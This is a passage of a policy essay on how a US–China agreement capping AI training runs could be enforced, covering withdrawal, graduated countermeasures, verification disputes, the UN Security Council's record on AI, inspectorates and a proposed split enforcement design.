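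Finke expects little from punishment. He assumes that neither power can switch off the other's chips, and concludes that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also proposes that the agreement expire after five years, with an optional two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when AI development could safely resume.

A notice period works poorly against a cheating government, because only a law-abiding one observes it. If A discovered B's cluster and gave four months' notice, A would have to keep to the cap for those four months while B finished its run. To avoid this, an agreement could require at least four months' notice for ordinary withdrawal but let a party respond to a breach by suspending its obligations within days. The United States used both withdrawal and suspension at once when it left the INF Treaty. But a government could then invent a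 breach to skip the notice period, so the agreement would need some outside check, such as an inspectorate's report of an undeclared cluster, before a party could suspend. The report should come from the inspectors rather than from a policy organ, because a vote would take time and B might win it.

### Why might leaving reward the cheat?

If A withdraws, the cap that B was breaking no longer exists, so B can run its cluster openly and build a larger one. Inspections also end, so A can no longer monitor B's declared sites or the hidden one. B has a head start because its engineers have been working on a forbidden model while A's have not. Russia was in a similar position when the INF Treaty ended, because it had already deployed a missile that the treaty banned.

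In the game, the collapse still hurts B, which earns 1 a period instead of 3. But A suffers the same loss, which makes its threat hard to believe. Once A has discovered the cheating, it would do better to accept an apology and return to mutual restraint than to carry out its threat, and B can work this out in advance. Downs and colleagues describe permanent collapse as the most extreme punishment, and theorists call it the "grim" strategy. A real government's allies, companies and diplomats would press it to negotiate instead.

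The threat is therefore most believable when A has little to lose by leaving. Moscow could believe that Reagan might abandon the ABM Treaty because he wanted the missile defences it banned. An American government that regarded AI limits as a burden could threaten to leave just as convincingly, but B would then have to wonder whether complying would keep A in the agreement. Deterrence works best if A values the agreement enough to stay when B complies but would plausibly leave when B doesn't. A treaty's text can't create that attitude, which can also change with an election.

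If one side leads in AI, the threat of withdrawal deters the two sides unequally. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose an unrestricted race would be worth 2 per period to the leader and nothing to the laggard, instead of 1 to each. The laggard then has more to fear from the agreement's collapse, so the threat deters it from cheating if detection takes up to 8.7 periods. The leader has less to fear and is deterred only if detection takes up to 3.8 periods, so on these figures its compliance is the greater concern.

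But the laggard may also gain more from cheating, because a secret training run could let it catch up while the leader stands still. If cheating is worth 6 to the laggard instead of 5, its limit falls back to 6.6, the same as when the two sides were equal. Which effect is larger depends on whether the laggard expects to catch up in secret. China has more reason to doubt this if it needs foreign chips that the United States can withhold.

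If the leading country thinks its lead could become permanent, it probably won't sign. Daley considers limited monitoring plausible only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A high q therefore gives the leading country a reason to stay out, as well as making withdrawal a weak deterrent.

### What could the injured side do without leaving?

Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment is sufficient if the violator loses at least as much as it gained. The punishment need not be fair, resemble the offence or match the harm done. This is in tension with the law of countermeasures, which requires a response to be proportionate to the breach. If B's undeclared cluster had not yet harmed anyone, a lawful response might be too small to outweigh the value of the model that B hoped to train.

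Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. His examples of graduated consequences are closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets. Combining these with remedies that the two governments already use, A might respond to the hidden cluster in steps:

1. On the first day, A asks B to switch the cluster off until inspectors have seen it. An innocent B would lose a few days of computing.
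2. If B refuses, A stops exports of chips, spare parts and software to B, and withholds data that it owes B under the agreement.
3. If the inspectors find signs of a forbidden run, or B keeps them out, A suspends its own limits for a fixed period and states what would restore them.
4. If B carries on, A gives notice of withdrawal.

The first step matters most because it is the only one that could affect a training run in progress. Daley wants continuous records from the chips and a rapid challenge process for the same reason. Without them, B would probably have its model before A reached the third step.

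A breach of AI limits would be harder to reverse than one involving a radar or a missile. Moscow could demolish its radar at Krasnoyarsk in view of satellites. B could promise to delete its model, but the file might fit on a few hard drives, and inspectors could not confirm that no copy remained. A suspension that ended when B "returned to compliance" would therefore leave B with part of what it had gained.

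A could make cheating less attractive by preparing to catch up, for example by keeping a large cluster built and powered but within the limits. In the game, if A's preparations reduced the value of B's lasting lead from 6 a period to 4, the threat of collapse would deter B for q up to 0.59 instead of 0.36. Harsher punishment would help less, since sanctions that cut B's payoff after a failed attempt from 1 a period to zero would raise the maximum q only to 0.46. But A could also use the standby cluster to cheat, and B would recognize this. Limits on how many chips each side may own would rule out such a cluster, and both governments would then rely on finding violations early.

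Mutual control of each other's chips would avoid many of these problems, but neither government has agreed to it.

### Would only China cheat?

Some American critics think AI arms control would bind the United States more than China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours it because "Beijing intends to cheat". They say American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure its members ignored it. China is also behind in advanced models and the chips that run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

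Dodge and Hochberg support the prediction about China with analogies to Germany, which broke the Versailles Treaty after the First World War without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which had a very poor record on arms control. They also claim that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and escapes enforcement. They are even more pessimistic about verification, arguing that the same AI model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and inspectors would see no difference. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle section of the article, which includes this argument.

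The verification argument is a good objection to a treaty limiting how people use AI models, but not to a cap on training them. Daley, who is not optimistic about verification, still describes a large training run as a "reasonably visible industrial event" that needs chips, power and coordination, and that can leave evidence before the model is finished. Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger argument about hidden purchases. They cite a case in Singapore in which three men faced fraud charges over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

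Their alternative has the same problem. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent as broadly as possible, but admit that Washington does not enforce these controls rigorously now. Smugglers who can evade an AI agreement's inspectors can also evade export controls. If the controls do work, they strengthen the American threat to leave an agreement, because a China without the best chips would have more to fear from an open race.

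The American record is also less clean than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Chayes and Chayes doubt that democracies are more law-abiding, and cite *Diggs v. Shultz*, a 1972 case about a law that let Americans import chrome from Rhodesia despite a binding UN embargo. The court held that Congress may override a treaty. In the early years of the first SALT agreement, the United States covered missile silos during building work, although it had promised not to hide anything from Soviet satellites. It has also left trade rulings in China's favour unimplemented for years. Dodge and Hochberg have a point that an American company that secretly broke a law implementing a treaty would risk prosecution and leaks to the press. But an American government can withdraw openly or change its interpretation of the rules, and Beijing would have to plan for both.

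Chayes and Chayes reply that every alleged Soviet arms-control violation except Krasnoyarsk was open to argument. This was too generous. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention. The programme was enormous, and there were no inspectors to find it. The United States, which had ended its own programme, complied. That is almost exactly the situation Dodge and Hochberg fear. But the Soviet Union mostly kept to the numerical limits on its long-range missiles, which satellites could count, and the ABM Treaty's basic bargain held for thirty years.

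These cases suggest that the means of checking mattered more than the character of the government, although a few Soviet examples cannot prove how China would behave. They are a reason to avoid an AI agreement without inspections, or a deep one whose inspectors could miss a cluster like B's. A government that shared Dodge and Hochberg's view of China could still consider the shallower bargain that Daley examines, in which each side declares its training runs above a certain size and opens them to monitoring, but may continue them. If China hid its runs, the United States would have given up some secrecy about its own but would not have slowed down.

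## What could a multilateral body still do?

Even the shallower bargain that Daley examines would need someone to monitor each side's training runs. The United States and China could send inspectors to each other's sites, or they could create an international inspectorate while keeping the Security Council out of their disputes. An inspectorate could do useful work without the Council's backing, but the two governments would first have to agree to create one.

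### What Washington and Beijing have said

At the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the US representative said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the same position in New Delhi the following February. In September 2026 he told the Council that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). But he left room for cooperation. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international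 dialogue on new technologies, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in May 2026 that China supports the UN "in playing its central role" in governing AI, according to ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026). In October, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026), he called the Security Council "the core of the collective security mechanism" but complained that developed countries have too many seats on it. He did not offer in either statement to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. China is also building its own organisation. At a Shanghai conference in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation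 Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

The two governments' conduct differs less than their statements, and both seem to want a UN that cannot coerce them. Two weeks before Kratsios spoke, the United States sponsored the IAEA's referral of Iran to the Council, and China voted against it. The United States therefore accepts referral when another state is accused, and China's support for the UN does not always extend to coercion.

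### The Council's record on AI

Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said at that meeting that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired another meeting in 2024, and South Korea's president chaired a debate in September 2025.

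These meetings have produced very little agreed text. On 31 December 2025 four of the Council's fifteen members, Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece, issued a joint statement promising to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work. France was the only permanent member among them. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI. The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution on the subject. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that many of the 2025 talks on AI and security, inside and outside the UN, had got no further than agreeing on terms and listing concerns.

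On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Council, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Britain and France wanted international standards or rules. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* read this as a reference to the United States.

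Latvia, which held the presidency in November, organised another debate and worked with Greece to set up an informal expert group on emerging threats. But its ambassador said the Council intended to leave global rules for AI to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The day before the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

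*Aware but Unwired* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, explains that the Council is unlikely to go much further because its permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a dedicated body on AI. The paper recommends smaller steps, such as holding regular briefings and clarifying when AI creates a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. In the hypothetical case, that clarification could help A, because the Council might agree in advance that a secret training run above the cap is such a threat. B could still veto a finding that it had carried one out.

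### Facts that both sides would have to answer

The UN already has a body that reports on AI without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel's 40 members presented their first report the following July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's leaders, Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. An AI inspectorate could divide the work the same way, with experts establishing the facts and governments drawing the conclusions. But the panel studies AI in general, cannot enter data centres, and has a three-year mandate.

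Inspectors have contradicted a veto holder before. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents describing a purchase from Niger were not authentic. Ten days later the United States and Britain gave up seeking the Council's authority for war, because they lacked the votes and France had threatened a veto. They then invaded without it. The inspectors could not stop the invasion, but they gave other governments a good reason to withhold their approval.

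Those inspectors were examining Iraq, so the precedent fits a false accusation better than a hidden violation. If A wrongly accused B, an inspectorate could clear B in a way that B's own denials could not. If B was guilty, the inspectorate could publish the building's location, its power consumption and the date of B's last declaration. The agreement could require B to reply in writing within five days. Other governments could then compare the report with B's reply, or would know that B had not replied.

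Neither power could veto such a report, but either could leave the inspectorate short of money. Their assessed contributions make up more than two-fifths of the UN's regular budget, and an AI inspectorate that relied on members' contributions would probably depend even more on the two countries. It could protect itself by charging a small fee for every chip it registered.

### Grounds for other states to act

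A government that has not promised to sell chips to B does not need a finding to refuse. A finding matters to governments that want to act but do not want to look as if they are just taking A's side.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include the United States and China, has a rule that applies without a vote by the Security Council or the IAEA's Board. Under guidelines the group revised in 2011, members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state while the Board is considering a report from IAEA inspectors that the state has breached its safeguards agreement. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and the group can make exceptions. In 2008, after American lobbying, it allowed nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the NPT.

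Trade law is a modest obstacle to export bans. WTO rules generally forbid them but make an exception for measures that carry out a state's duties under the UN Charter, such as sanctions the Security Council has ordered. A government acting only on an inspectorate's report would have to claim the separate exception for essential security, as the United States does for its chip controls.

This function would help Washington more than Beijing. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works to secure supply chains for chips and rare earths. Its 24 signatories include the Netherlands, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles separately. If A were the United States, these governments could cite the inspectors' report when tightening their own controls on B. If A were China, it would have few foreign suppliers to persuade, though it could restrict its own exports of gallium and rare earths.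 Beijing would therefore probably resist any automatic link between an inspectorate's findings and export controls.

### Complaints in private

The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners of war and other detainees, and normally reports what it finds only to the authority holding them. Governments admit its delegates partly because of this confidentiality. The organisation reserves the right to speak out if serious violations continue.

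An AI inspectorate could offer a similar bargain. A could show its satellite images or intercepted messages to the inspectorate's staff without giving them to B. Neutral experts could then visit the cluster and tell A only whether a run had exceeded the cap, revealing nothing about B's code. Washington and Moscow had nobody to do this in the dispute over the 9M729 missile. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September has no neutral staff either.

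Privacy also gives a guilty government time. B could finish its run during open-ended talks, so the inspectorate would have to publish its report after a fixed number of days.

The United States and China have already agreed to report nuclear accidents through an international agency. Both joined a convention, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, that requires a state to give notice of a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. Both opted out of the clause that would have sent disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Amodei asked the Security Council for international reporting of serious AI safety incidents, and Delangue, whose company disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent earlier in 2026, asked for stronger standards for disclosing them. Incident reporting looks like the easiest of the functions considered here to agree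 on, because a government can report an accident without accepting anyone's judgment of it.

### Enforcing the rules on everyone else

The Security Council can bind a state that has no veto and no protector among the permanent members. It can also make rules for all states. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it unanimously required every UN member to prohibit terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them. A similar resolution could require every government to register large computing clusters and stop companies from training models above a cap. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would suit this approach even better, since all five permanent members have already promised not to make biological weapons.

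But states other than the United States and China have little of the computing power. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Enforcement against these other states would prevent few forbidden training runs today. It would still close some gaps, such as a company moving its chips to a country outside the agreement, and it would matter more if dangerous training became cheaper.

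Britain, France and Russia could also veto action against themselves, and France has a leading AI developer in Mistral. Any of the five permanent members could shield an ally too, as Russia shielded Syria. An agreement that relied on the Council to deal with everyone else would therefore miss some states unless the five promised not to protect violators, and nobody could hold them to that promise.

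### One law for the powerful?

The five states that could block enforcement are also the five that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. Critics have long called this unjust. China denounced the NPT as discriminatory for years before joining in 1992. In 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration that the five had not disarmed. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

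Governments already make similar complaints about AI. At the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm done by "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador warned the Council in November 2026 against letting technology deepen existing inequalities. In a post that ETV Bharat's Malayalam site carried in full, he also objected to states denying others technology "through export control and licensing regimes". According to the Iranian newspaper Javan, Guterres told the same meeting that the countries with the most AI capability bear the most responsibility. Even Kratsios used the argument in New Delhi, when he criticised the Biden administration's chip export rules for putting partners such as India in a "second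 tier".

The objection is practical as well as moral. A state has less reason to join if it expects penalties that the great powers will never face, and states that stay outside can do damage. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, India and Pakistan complained that fifteen governments were making law for everyone.

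Defenders of partial enforcement can point to the NPT's record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees also helped, by persuading allies such as West Germany and Japan to do without a bomb. Still, a world without inspections seems unlikely to have fewer nuclear states.

That reply is weaker for a cap on AI training than for nuclear weapons. The NPT aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and five states could keep theirs without defeating that purpose. A training cap aims to prevent certain models from existing at all, and the two states most able to build them would escape enforcement. Partial enforcement makes more sense against AI-assisted biological weapons, which a small group in almost any country might try to make.

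An AI agreement could reduce the unfairness in two ways. It could apply the same cap to every country, so that only the penalties differed, whereas the NPT gives its members different rights. It could also promise countries that accept the cap access to chips and tested models, much as the NPT promises its members help with peaceful nuclear energy. Many developing countries are already asking for something close to this.

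### A split design

An agreement could have one set of rules and one inspectorate, but two ways of dealing with a violation. A bilateral commission would hear disputes between the United States and China, and every other case would go to a policy organ that could refer it to the Security Council. This design combines parts of the treaties and drafts already described and does not come from a published proposal. It is closest to the two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

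| Task | The United States or China is accused by the other | A state without a veto is accused |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | Inspectors report to all members | Inspectors report to all members |
| Adjudication | A commission of the two, in private, for ten days | The policy organ, by majority vote |
| Enforcement | Countermeasures, then suspension and withdrawal | Referral, then any sanctions the Council orders |
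| If they still disagree | Each side acts on its own judgment | The majority prevails, unless a permanent member vetoes the sanctions |

Suppose the inspectors find B's undeclared cluster on the day a forbidden run begins. They send their report to A and B at once and publish it ten days later. A asks B to switch the cluster off until inspectors have visited. If B is innocent, it can admit them within the week and file the missing form, and A has no reason to retaliate. If B refuses, the run will be about 29% complete by the deadline at a third of full speed, or 86% complete at full speed. A may then suspend its own limits and withhold chips, and other governments may use the published report to justify their own controls. Nothing in the design can force B to stop. Compared with a bilateral agreement, A gains a neutral report and the support of any governments that find it convincing.

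Suppose the same cluster is in C, a country without a veto that buys its chips from abroad. The policy organ votes within days, and C cannot block it. A and B both have reason to act, since neither wants a third country to overtake them while they respect the cap. If they agree, the Council could move quickly, as it did after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Sanctions would not disable the chips C already had, but would soon make them hard to repair or replace. If B wanted to protect C, however, it could veto the case, as it did the one against B.

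The hardest case lies between these two, when a company from B rents a cluster in C. Such cases could be common, given the Institute for Progress's forecast of how much computing power China will rent abroad. If the location of the chips decides who hears the case, it goes to the Council, where B has a veto. If the nationality of the user decides, it goes to the commission, where A and B may deadlock. It would probably be better to let both proceed, with the policy organ dealing with C's failure to declare the building and the commission with B's use of it. C would then be under pressure to cut off its tenant, and B could not veto a decision by C's own government.

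Judging from their public statements, each government would dislike a different part of this design. Washington already holds talks on AI with Beijing and might accept the commission, but Kratsios's rejection of global governance seems to rule out an inspectorate with a policy organ. Beijing supports a central role for the UN but has not offered to open its data centres. A two-power commission would also be hard to reconcile with its claim to speak for developing countries.
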